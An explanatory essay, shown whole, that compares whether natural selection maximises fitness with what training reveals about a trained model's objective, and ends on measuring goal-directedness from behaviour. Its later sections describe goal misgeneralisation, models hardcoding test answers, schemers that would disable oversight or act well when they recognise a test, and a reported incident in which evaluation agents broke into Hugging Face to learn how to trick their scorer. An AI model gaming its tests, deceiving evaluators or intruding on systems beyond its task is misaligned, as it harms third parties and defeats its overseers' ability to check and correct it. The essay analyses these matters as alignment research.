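People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. In regions with malaria, some people carry a gene variant that protects them from the disease if they have one copy, but causes sickle-cell anaemia if they have two. Suppose that fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. If the variant makes up a share q of all copies of the gene and people pair at random, the average fitness of their children is

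0.9(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) + 0.2q²

Mean fitness is highest, at about 0.911, when q is one ninth. Selection takes the population there from any starting mix. At that point, copies of both variants have the same average fitness, so neither spreads at the other's expense.

Average fitness is therefore at a maximum, but only about 20% of people have the best genotype, which has one copy of the protective variant. About 79% have no copy, and 1% have two. The best genotype can't spread to everyone because even when both parents have one copy, on average only half of their children have exactly one.

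Suppose everyone had the best genotype, with one copy of the allele, so that average fitness was 1. A quarter of their children would have no copies, half would have one and a quarter would have two, so average fitness would drop to 0.775. Selection would then raise it to 0.911, while reducing the share of people with the best genotype from 50% to 20%. This example therefore supports the claims about average fitness but not those about individuals.

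### A best response that makes everyone worse off

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two individuals each either cooperate or defect. Suppose that their numbers of offspring are as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Individuals meet at random, and each inherits its behaviour from a single parent. If a share x of the population defects, a cooperator has 3 − 3x offspring on average and a defector has 5 − 4x. Defectors always have more offspring, so they spread until nobody cooperates. Average fitness is 3 − x − x², which falls steadily as x rises, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects.

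Here the claims about average fitness fail, but the claims about individuals hold if we take the others' behaviour as given. Once everyone defects, an individual that switched to cooperating would have 0 offspring instead of 1. This state is a *Nash equilibrium*, because each individual's behaviour is the best response to what the others do. An observer who tested whether individuals could do better would therefore conclude that they maximise their fitness, even though comparing the population's average fitness with its earlier level would show a large fall.

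The conditional claim can fail too. In a biological version of rock-paper-scissors, each type outcompetes one rival and loses to another, and the population can cycle through the types without ever approaching a state in which every individual has the best trait.

### Moran's two genes

In the dilemma, average fitness falls because one individual's success depends on the behaviour of others. It can also fall when each genotype has a fixed fitness. Average fitness rises reliably with one gene, random mating and selection that acts only on survival, but in 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran constructed a model with two genes in which it falls and the population settles far from any peak.

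An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two genes lie on the same chromosome, one with variants A and a, the other with variants B and b. Each individual has two copies of the chromosome, and its fitness is 1 if the copies differ at both genes, 0.6 if they match at both and 0.4 if they differ at only one. The population begins with equal numbers of AB and ab chromosomes, which gives an average fitness of 0.8.

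When organisms make eggs or sperm, their chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces (recombination). Suppose this separates the two genes 10% of the time. Parents with one AB and one ab chromosome will sometimes pass on Ab or aB. A child who inherits Ab from one parent and AB from the other has two different versions of only one gene, so its fitness is 0.4. Average fitness falls to 0.753 in the next generation and 0.732 in the one after, and settles at 0.70.

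The population has stopped changing, although its average fitness would be higher with slightly more AB and ab chromosomes. Selection increases the numbers of these chromosomes, but recombination breaks them up just as fast. So a population can return to the same state after every small disturbance even though that state isn't a local maximum of average fitness.

### What Fisher's theorem says

R. A. Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, from 1930, seems to contradict all this. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to the *additive genetic variance* in fitness. This is the part of the variation in fitness that remains if each gene variant adds a fixed amount, its average effect, whatever other genes are present. Average fitness can still fall, and Fisher himself had constructed an example in which it does. Many readers took the theorem to mean that it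 never falls, because a variance can't be negative.

George Price proposed a solution in 1972. He read the theorem as describing only the part of the change in average fitness that would occur if the average effects of the gene variants stayed the same. For one generation, this part equals the additive genetic variance divided by average fitness.

In the prisoner's dilemma, average fitness can fall even when Fisher's formula gives an increase. When half of the population defects, cooperators have 1.5 offspring on average and defectors have 3, so average fitness is 2.25. In the next generation, two thirds of the population defects. If cooperators still had 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, average fitness would rise by 0.25, to 2.5. Fisher's formula, which divides the variance in fitness by average fitness, gives the same increase (0.5625 / 2.25 = 0.25). But everyone now meets more defectors,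 so cooperators have only 1 offspring on average and defectors 2.33, and average fitness falls by 0.36, to 1.89.

Some biologists regard the rise of 0.25 as the effect of natural selection and the rest of the change as the effect of a changed environment. Birch objects that selection also causes the rest, because it made defectors more common. This objection seems right. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggested, following Price, that the theorem describes selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the mix of genes. But selection can't act in the dilemma without changing that mix, so on this reading the theorem describes something that never happens there.

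The theorem is still true and may be useful in other ways. The geneticist Warren Ewens points out that it identifies the part of the change in average fitness that biologists can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. But it doesn't show that average fitness rises, let alone reaches a maximum.

### Grafen's links

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried instead to justify treating individuals as maximisers. His *Formal Darwinism* project connects the mathematics of changing gene frequencies to the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. The first part is an equation due to Price. If p is the frequency of a gene within an individual and w is the individual's number of offspring, then

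change in average p = covariance of w and p / average w

The first part of Grafen's argument is a simplified form of Price's equation, in which a gene spreads if its carriers have more offspring than average. The full equation has another term, which Grafen removes by assuming no mutation and fair inheritance. The second part is a set of feasible traits and a quantity to maximise, expected fitness relative to the population average.

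Grafen needs two more terms to connect them. There is *scope for selection* if some possible gene would be expected to change in frequency, even if nobody carries it. There is *potential for positive selection* if selection would favour some feasible trait if it were present. He then proves four links:

- If every individual has the best feasible trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, there is potential but no scope.
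- If individuals differ in fitness, there is scope, and the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best feasible trait.

Birch argues that the links don't prove that a settled population consists of maximisers, because having neither scope nor potential is different from having settled. The sickle-cell population settles when the protective variant reaches one ninth, although its members differ in fitness. There is still scope for selection by Grafen's definition, because an imaginary gene that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would spread. Conversely, a population in which everyone has one copy of the variant has neither scope nor potential, but it has not settled, because half of the next generation will lack the best genotype.

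Grafen's theorems still hold in these cases, but, as Okasha and Paternotte point out in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (2014), this limits what the theorems can support. They would hold even in a world where genetic obstacles nearly always kept the best trait from taking over. Biologists who assume that animals maximise fitness are assuming that such obstacles are rare, and the theorems don't show whether they are. If that assumption has worked well in research, its success is better evidence for it than the theorems are.

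Okasha and Paternotte do find a use for the third link, because two quantities that both satisfy it can differ only by a constant. The link therefore identifies the objective far more precisely than behaviour alone usually can, but an observer must know how gene frequencies change to apply it. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* (Crewe, Gratwick and Grafen, 2017) extended Grafen's project to populations in randomly changing environments, but left open how its results relate to the usual conditions for a stable strategy.

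### Hammerstein's streetcar

In 1996, Peter Hammerstein gave a different defence of the idea that individuals are maximisers. He compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before it reaches the end of the line. Genetic details determine where the temporary stops are. He argued that at the final stop the population is at a Nash equilibrium.

On this view, the sickle-cell population is at a temporary stop. Suppose a mutation produces a variant that protects against malaria and never causes anaemia, giving every carrier a fitness of 1. The population's average fitness is 0.911, so the variant's frequency would grow by about 10% per generation while it was rare. The population would leave its old equilibrium, and eventually everyone would be protected. In the dilemma, universal defection is already a final stop, even though average fitness is lowest there.

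Hammerstein's reply explains how genetic obstacles might disappear, but not whether they will. The right mutation has to occur, and the environment has to stay the same for long enough. If people eradicated malaria first, the population would never reach the final stop for malaria resistance. Birch adds that the reply gives mutation an essential role, because without it selection would hold the sickle-cell population at its temporary stop forever.

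In the same article, Birch suggests a more sympathetic reading of Grafen, in which he and Hammerstein both use a stricter definition of equilibrium that the sickle-cell population doesn't meet. The claim about individuals is then true, but it remains to be shown that real populations tend to reach this stricter equilibrium.

### Inclusive fitness

Biologists who agree that organisms behave like maximisers still have to say what organisms maximise. Some animals give up offspring to help relatives, so it can't just be the number of their own offspring. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton proposed *inclusive fitness*, which counts the effects of an individual's behaviour on its own offspring and on those of others. Each effect on another individual is weighted by the genetic relatedness between the two, r, which is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for cousins.

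According to *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours a behaviour that costs the individual c offspring and gives a relative b extra offspring if

rb > c

Suppose a bird gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more. Then rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so genes for this behaviour should spread. Genes for giving the same help to a cousin should not spread, since rb is then 0.375.

Inclusive fitness leaves out the help that an individual receives. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, regard this as an advantage over counting offspring. They argue that an organism can look designed to maximise a quantity only if its own behaviour controls that quantity. A bird's number of offspring depends partly on whether its siblings carry genes for helping, which the bird can't change.

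Agreement with Hamilton's rule can be weaker evidence than it looks. In the most general version of the rule, biologists obtain the benefit b and the cost c by fitting a statistical model to the reproductive success of the whole population. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) explains that the rule then restates the change in the gene's frequency in more detail. Birch compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election exactly when the candidate wins more than 269 electoral votes. This version can help organise explanations, but agreement with it is no evidence that animals maximise anything. By contrast, a biologist who measures the costs, benefits and relatedness separately and then predicts behaviour makes a prediction that could turn out to be false.

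### The case for folk inclusive fitness

In 2019 Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argued that biologists had chosen the wrong quantity. They proposed *folk inclusive fitness*, which adds back the effects of help and harm from others. It counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it could raise only with help, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help.

*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes several cases that Fromhage and his colleagues used. In one, animals breed in pairs, and one member can raise two offspring only if the other helps. One of the two decides which of them breeds. If it helps, its inclusive fitness is 2r. If it breeds, it has two offspring, but both depend on its partner's help, so Hamilton's definition seems to exclude them. It should therefore always choose to help, which is absurd. By the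 same reasoning, a termite queen that depends entirely on her workers would have an inclusive fitness of zero, and selection would never favour becoming a queen.

In another case, two children are drowning and their parent can save only one. The parent raised one child alone and the other with help. If offspring raised with help don't count, the parent should save the child raised without help, although how the children were raised should make no difference now.

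Wild and West reply that inclusive fitness leaves out only the help that differs from the population average. Let Δ be how much more the first member of a pair helps than average. Each unit of extra helping costs it two offspring of its own and gives its partner two, so

inclusive fitness = population average + (−2 + 2r)Δ

This falls as Δ rises unless the two are clones, so the first member should breed. Likewise, if a queen with f offspring swapped roles with a worker who is her full sister, she would lose f offspring and gain credit for only f/2. Both drowning children count equally.

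This reply fits the way biologists build their models, but Fromhage and Jennions had some reason for their reading. Hamilton wrote of removing everything due to the individual's social environment, and even Birch, who defends inclusive fitness, credits a queen's larvae to the workers who rear them. Levin and Grafen are more precise than Hamilton. They remove only the effects of social behaviour that varies genetically, so the absurd conclusions no longer follow.

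### Counting the same offspring twice

Wild and West also object that folk inclusive fitness counts some offspring twice. Suppose that a gene makes a bird give up two offspring to provide its full siblings with three more in total. When the gene is rare, carriers get back 1.5 offspring on average, because each sibling has a one-in-two chance of carrying it too. That is less than the 2 they give up, so the gene dies out. Hamilton's rule gives the same result, since ½ × 3 is less than 2.

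Under folk inclusive fitness, a carrier's total is its own net loss of 0.5 plus 1.5 for the extra offspring its siblings have because of its help. The result is +1, which wrongly suggests that the gene should spread. Fromhage and Jennions recognised this problem but argued that it would be negligible if the gene rarely had any effect. Wild and West answer that a gene can be rare in the population and still common among the relatives who interact.

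Fromhage and Jennions also proposed a correction based on how an individual's score would change if it alone behaved differently. A bird that didn't help would still receive 1.5 offspring from its siblings, so it would score 1.5 instead of 1. Helping therefore lowers its score by 0.5, which equals the inclusive-fitness effect.

The correction works because the bird receives the same 1.5 offspring whatever it does. The two measures then differ only by a constant, so an observer can't tell from the bird's choices which one it maximises. Constant help also can't affect which option is best, so Wild and West's objection that the bird doesn't control the help it receives is a weak reason to reject folk inclusive fitness. Their stronger objection is that the measure gets the direction of selection wrong without the correction and gives biologists no advantage over inclusive fitness with it.

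### When effects don't add up

Inclusive fitness is also hard to define when the combined effect of two individuals' behaviour differs from the sum of their separate effects. If two animals catch more by hunting together than they would in total by hunting alone, it isn't obvious how much credit each should get for the extra food. Wild and West divide the extra equally in their model and assume that selection is weak. Levin and Grafen accept that nobody has shown inclusive fitness to be well defined in every case, but defend it as an approximation.

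A maximised quantity may still exist in such cases, but it can be an odd one. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, consider animals that sacrifice themselves with probability z to help a neighbour. An animal's expected number of offspring is proportional to (1 − z)(1 + az′), where z′ is the neighbour's probability of sacrifice and a measures the benefit. If R is the relatedness between neighbours and mutations have small effects, selection leads to the value of z that maximises

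(1 − z)(1 + az)^R

With a = 5 and R = ½, this is 0.2. The population's average number of offspring is then proportional to 1.6, but it would be proportional to 1.8 if z were 0.4. The animals behave as if they maximised the first factor times the square root of the second, which is neither their own number of offspring nor any other animal's. Lehmann and Rousset regard such descriptions as formally correct but of little help in understanding the biology.

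### Checking the conditions case by case

Birch concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a universal law that selection maximises fitness. He proposes that biologists instead find the conditions under which selection does maximise fitness, and then check whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. They would need to know how the organisms mated, how their fitness depended on one another, and whether mutation could overcome any genetic obstacles before the environment changed.

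Sceptics argue that maximised traits should be rare because the conditions for maximisation are rare. Birch argues in the other direction that if a trait seems close to a maximum, we have reason to think the rare conditions held. Biologists can then look for independent evidence of those conditions, without which the argument would be circular.

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually skip this check because they seldom know the genes behind a behaviour. They bet that they can predict how the behaviour evolves without knowing its genetics, which Grafen calls the *phenotypic gambit*. Birch thinks the bet is a good way to generate hypotheses, but that biologists shouldn't regard a hypothesis as knowledge until they know that the genetics allow it.

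The bacteria that Dekel and Alon studied seem to meet the conditions well. A bacterium reproduces by dividing, so its offspring inherit its whole genotype unless a mutation occurs. Dekel and Alon also kept the supply of lactose constant for hundreds of generations. It is therefore less surprising that the bacteria evolved to the predicted peak.

The great tits of Wytham Wood are a harder case because they reproduce sexually and a pair's best clutch size may depend on how many young its neighbours raise. The experiment that moved offspring between nests suggests that pairs laid about the right number of eggs, but it doesn't show that the genetic conditions held. If the ability to lay the right number depended on a genotype that didn't breed true, as protection from malaria does, many pairs would keep laying the wrong number however long selection continued.

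## What does training reveal about the objective of a trained model?

Unlike biologists, who have to work out what natural selection favoured in the past, the developers of a machine-learning model choose the *training signal*, the reward or loss that a learning algorithm uses to adjust the model. They can also record every score. But even when they know the highest possible score, as in a simple video game, a model can reach it in training without acquiring the objective they intended.

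### How a training signal changes a model

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. *Gradient descent* calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, a measure of how badly the network did, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Flint's program for the square root of two does this with a single number. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, and the training algorithm then changes the parameters to make rewarded actions more likely.

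Suppose a tiny network controls a game character that can step left or right, and a step towards a coin earns a reward of 1. The network has two inputs. One, x₁, shows the direction of the coin, and the other, x₂, shows the direction of the far end of the level, with positive numbers meaning "to the right". The network computes s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and steps right with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). After each step to the right, a standard learning rule adds this amount to each weight wᵢ:

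learning rate × reward × (1 − p) × xᵢ

In every training level, the coin is at the far right end. Let x₁ be 1 and x₂ be 3, because the end of the level is a bigger feature of the picture than the coin. Both weights start at zero, so p is 50%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first rewarded step raises w₁ by 0.05 and w₂ by 0.15, which brings p to 62%. After enough steps, p reaches 99%.

If someone puts the coin to the character's left, x₁ becomes −1. The network still steps right 97.5% of the time, because the end of the level affects its choice nine times as much as the coin does. If the two inputs had affected its choice equally, the network would also have reached 99% in training, but it would step right only half the time with the coin on the left.

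The reward was a multiplier in the learning rule. The finished network doesn't store it anywhere and runs without it. A larger network could learn to represent its reward, but the learning rule doesn't require this.

### The coin at the end of the level

The tiny network is a simplified version of a real experiment with a game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether trained agents can handle levels they haven't seen. With enough training, the agents learned to play nearly optimally on every level the game could generate.

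But those new levels also had the coin at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" still predicted the same actions. The likelihood ratio between them stays at 1, even after 200 million actions.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested trained agents on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues something else.

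Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 changed levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. This was only slightly better than a program that could only move or jump to the right, which collected 55.50% of the coins because they often lay in its path. Armstrong and his colleagues think the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and traps. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

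Changed levels can settle the question quickly. Suppose an agent seeking coins would collect 90% of the coins in these levels, and an agent going right would collect 55%. Each coin collected favours "get the coin" by 90 / 55, or about 1.6 to 1, and each coin missed favours "go right" by 45 / 10, or 4.5 to 1. If an agent collects 59 coins in 100 levels, the result therefore favours "go right" by more than 100 trillion to 1.

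Small changes to the training levels can also change what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. If going right collects about 55% of such coins, an agent that always went right would miss the coin in only 0.9% of training levels. A developer might not notice so few misses in the average score, but they were enough to affect what the agents learned. Rohin Shah and co-authors replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to learn to find them anywhere.

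It is hard to say in advance how much variety is enough. In another of the 2021 experiments, agents learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. They kept using the corner as a proxy even when the cheese could be anywhere in a fairly large area around it.

Armstrong and his colleagues resolved the ambiguity differently. Their proprietary algorithm used observations from some changed levels, without any reward from them, to produce two candidate objectives, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures, which added one bit of information that the original training levels could not have supplied. After further training on the chosen objective, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins.

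### More than one proxy

Sometimes the training signal doesn't determine which behaviour counts as a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The goal in training was both yellow and a line, so the reward didn't specify whether colour or shape should matter.

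In the coin experiment, the agent could also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

This agent had an *actor*, which chose the actions, and a *critic*, which predicted future reward and helped to train the actor. The critic's predictions were highest when the character was next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. The same training had taught the actor to go right and the critic to value being next to the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. We therefore can't assume that the model had a single objective.

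It is also unclear whether the actor has an objective at all or just a habit. *Risks from learned optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes a model that an algorithm has optimised from a model that is itself an optimiser. A *learned optimiser*, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, searches among options for the one that scores best by some internal standard. A CoinRun agent would go through the wall whether it had a fixed set of reactions, such as moving right and jumping when a monster is near, or predicted where several routes lead and took the one that ends furthest to the right.

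Langosco and colleagues point out that a model can misgeneralise without being a learned optimiser, and that a learned optimiser can have exactly the objective its developers intended. They do not claim that their own agents search. Determining whether a model is searching or following a habit requires other evidence, such as what happens inside the model.

### Does a model come to seek its reward?

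Agents trained on levels with randomly placed coins learn to go for the coin wherever it is, but this doesn't show that they seek reward. The coin is the only source of reward in those levels, so "get the coin" and "get reward" predict the same actions, just as "get the coin" and "go right" did when the coin was always at the right-hand end. Testing whether an agent seeks the coin or the reward would require a level in which the coin earns nothing and something else does, and the agent would need a way to know this.

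Alex Turner argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people often get this wrong. Suppose developers reward a robot for putting away rubbish. On Turner's account, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish, looking for it and putting it in the bin. He draws two conclusions:

- Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.
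- Reward is not best understood as a utility function, because its effect is to shape the agent's computations, not to express how good an outcome is.

The tiny network supports the second conclusion, since its reward only changed two weights. The first conclusion is a prediction about what agents will learn, and it doesn't follow from the second. If a model had a computation that predicts reward and seeks it, a learning rule that strengthens whatever led to reward would strengthen that computation too.

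In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, reward both trains the agent and defines what the agent should maximise. In a 2026 talk, the philosopher de Font Reaulx separated these two roles and proposed an alternative in which reward is only evidence about what is valuable. People can change how much they want something without any new reward. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

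The writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*. This is clearly true of some designs, such as a program that learns to predict how much reward each plan will earn and then carries out the plan with the highest prediction, because a representation of reward determines its choices.

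Others argue more generally that strong training favours models that pursue reward. Any proxy will fail in some situation, so the more varied the training is, the more often a model that relies on proxies will lose reward. A model that works out what will earn reward in each new task avoids these losses. This is a good reason to expect crude proxies to disappear, but training can also replace them with better proxies. Agents trained with randomly placed coins learned to go for coins, which they could do without representing reward.

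### Where the comparison with natural selection fails

Natural selection can also favour a proxy over the thing that determines success. Langosco and colleagues note that people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy than when trained on the true reward itself.

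Natural selection needs a population of variants and has to wait for useful mutations, whereas gradient descent works on a single model and calculates which way to move every parameter. A useless gene can also spread because it sits next to a useful one, but the gradient is zero for a parameter that has no effect on the output. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because it can strengthen only actions that the model tries, a limitation that Alchian's firms shared.

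Before developers train language models with rewards, they train them to predict a vast amount of human text. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that models therefore need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. Evolution had no such concepts to build on when it shaped what animals want. The essay acknowledges, however, that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it.

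A language model's training data may also include descriptions of how developers train models. A model that understood its training could choose its behaviour partly to influence how further training changes it, whereas a bird does not lay eggs to influence how its species evolves.

### The behavioural selection model

The *behavioural selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, takes this possibility into account. Mallen restated it in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. According to the model, training keeps some *cognitive patterns*, the computations that drive an AI system's behaviour, and weakens others. The remaining patterns influence what the system does once people are using it.

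Mallen draws a causal graph of what a pattern's actions can lead to. In a simple version, the actions affect whether the system does well on a task, which affects its reward, which affects whether training keeps the pattern. The last node is the pattern's influence on behaviour in deployment. We can predict which patterns will survive by asking which ones' actions do most to get them selected. Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that would do well by this standard.

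Suppose developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. The model can sometimes pass by writing the expected answers directly into the code instead of solving the problem. All three kinds of pattern would lead it to do so:

| Pattern | What it aims for | Why it cheats in training | What it may do in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment for its own sake | Passing the tests earns reward | Find new ways to get reward when they become available |
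| Schemer | Power over the long term, for the sake of almost any goal | Passing the tests helps it keep its influence | Disable oversight or take power from people |
| Kludge | A collection of proxies, such as passing visible tests or flattering the user | It has acquired passing the tests as an aim | Keep following the proxies, with little skill at unprecedented strategies |

As in the coin problem, a record of cheating in training doesn't show why the model cheats. Mallen complains that people often fail to distinguish cheating from its motives, although the motive strongly affects what a more capable model would do.

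The three patterns fit equally well only if each produces exactly the behaviour that training rewards most. In practice, training stops before that point. A kludge may contain a proxy that fails on some tasks, and a schemer may lose a little time thinking about its plans. A developer who could measure such differences would have some evidence from training, but the differences might be as small as the 0.9% of coins in the earlier example.

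Changing the conditions is also less reliable here than it was in CoinRun. The coin agent could not know that a level with a displaced coin was a test. A schemer that recognised a test would have a reason to behave as it did in training, since bad behaviour might lead its developers to retrain it. Changing the conditions can distinguish a schemer from a kludge only if the schemer thinks its actions no longer affect its training, or makes a mistake.

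Mallen thinks the model is quite useful for predicting motives in the short to medium term, but says it leaves out important causes, mainly reflection, which he thinks might be the dominant influence on AI systems' eventual motives. He also expects culture to matter, as it does for people, once AI systems are stable enough to pass ideas to one another. Motives could then change during deployment, and the training record would be even weaker evidence of what they are.

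Researchers often don't collect evidence that would separate such motives. *From personas to intentions* argues that most methods for studying the "personas" of language models describe behaviour in familiar conditions or explore it unsystematically. It warns that training could improve a model's results on safety evaluations without changing its underlying motives. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with sponsored essays was a better test because it looked for the models' stated preferences in a new setting.

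### Weighing motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of cybersecurity skills, some of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers two main explanations. The agents may have wanted solutions to their tasks, or they may have wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

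The investigators had AI systems read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI systems tagged 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer, or access to it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 agents had both tags, so the tags alone hardly favour either explanation. When the AI systems had to pick one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

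What the agents already had is better evidence. Each task asked for a piece of data as proof of success, and the agents had found a way to produce this data days before the attack. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, made the same point in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026): the agents went on coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned their attention to the scorer. If an agent that wanted only answers had a 10% chance of continuing, and one that wanted to get past the scorer had a 90% chance, continuing would favour the second motive by 9 to 1. (These percentages are invented, but the direction is clear.)

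OpenAI had not set up any check on how the agents obtained the data, so they could have got a perfect score just by submitting it. An observer who saw only their actions and the scoring rule might have concluded that they weren't interested in a high score, but their written reasoning showed that they were mistaken about the rule.

The agents wanted to trick the scorer, but that doesn't show why they wanted to. A fitness-seeker would do it for the reward, while a kludge might do it because passing tests had become one of its aims. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, which doesn't fit an agent that cares only about its own score. But several of them had reasoned that they were unlikely to pass anyway, so they gave up little by stopping. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why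 they followed one another's requests.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in this analysis. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might seek records of other attempts for reasons unrelated to solving its task. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and were just looking for something useful. The AI systems that did the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

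An experiment could test the explanation more directly by running the same agents again and telling them, convincingly, that nobody would check how they got their answers. If they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, most of them should now submit their answers and stop. The investigators couldn't do this for the model behind about 95% of the agents, because they couldn't query it, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

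## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

METR's investigators could read what the OpenAI agents had written about their aims. A great tit leaves no such record, so an observer can only study its behaviour. A system's *goal-directedness* is the degree to which we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. Several researchers have tried to make this definition precise, and most start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

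### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

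This strategy works well on people, most other mammals and chess programs. Dennett also applied it to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician had told him always wants the best way to the ground. He held that any system truly has beliefs if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. On this view, whether something has a belief is an objective matter, but an observer can find out only by testing how well the strategy predicts its behaviour.

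A system can therefore have goals without containing any particular kind of internal state. But treating lightning as if it had goals predicts fairly well where it will strike, and so does physics. To measure goal-directedness, an observer has to decide how good the predictions must be and what to compare them with.

### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining a system by its goal with explaining it by its mechanism. It calls a system an *agent* if an observer describes it by the objective it optimises, and a *device* if the observer uses a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is more clearly an agent, because a mechanical description of its network would be a huge list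 of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

The test used paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends only on its previous move and the cell in front of it. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and it usually takes a quickest route, with an unknown rate of mistakes. The method calculates the path's average probability across all the devices, does the same for the agents, and compares the two averages.

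Suppose something moves 20 steps down an empty corridor, and each step is the single best move towards one balloon. An agent would produce this path with probability 1/4 × 1/21, or 1/84, where 1/4 is the chance of picking the right balloon and 1/21 comes from averaging over all possible rates of mistakes. A device would produce it with probability 6 / (21 × 22 × 23), or 1/1,771, because its rule could have favoured any of the four directions. The path is therefore about 21 times as likely to come from an agent if agents and devices are equally likely beforehand.

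However, a wind-up toy that can only roll forwards would take the same path. The ratio also depends on which goals the observer considered. If the grid held 100 balloons and only one lay in that direction, the probability of an agent taking this path would fall to 1/2,100, and the path would be slight evidence for a device.

The likelihood ratios below follow from the results that Orseau and colleagues report.

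| Path | Favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Round in circles | Device | over 250 million to 1 |
| Forwards, turning at each wall | Device | at least 30 million to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The system that took 66 steps did much worse than it could have, but it provides stronger evidence of a goal than the one that went straight to a balloon. The 66-step system's balloon was hard to reach, so a device would seldom have got there.

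Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It favours a device by about a trillion to 1 if we assume that agents always keep the same goal, but an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if we assume that they can change goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective, because it depends on what the observer knows and assumes.

They also describe a general version that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. A device's program can then include instructions for finding the best action for a goal, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed the length of those instructions. Penalising slow programs avoids this limit, but it penalises devices for calculations that agents do without penalty, so almost everything may look like an agent. They propose handicapping the agents to correct for this.

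### How much better than chance?

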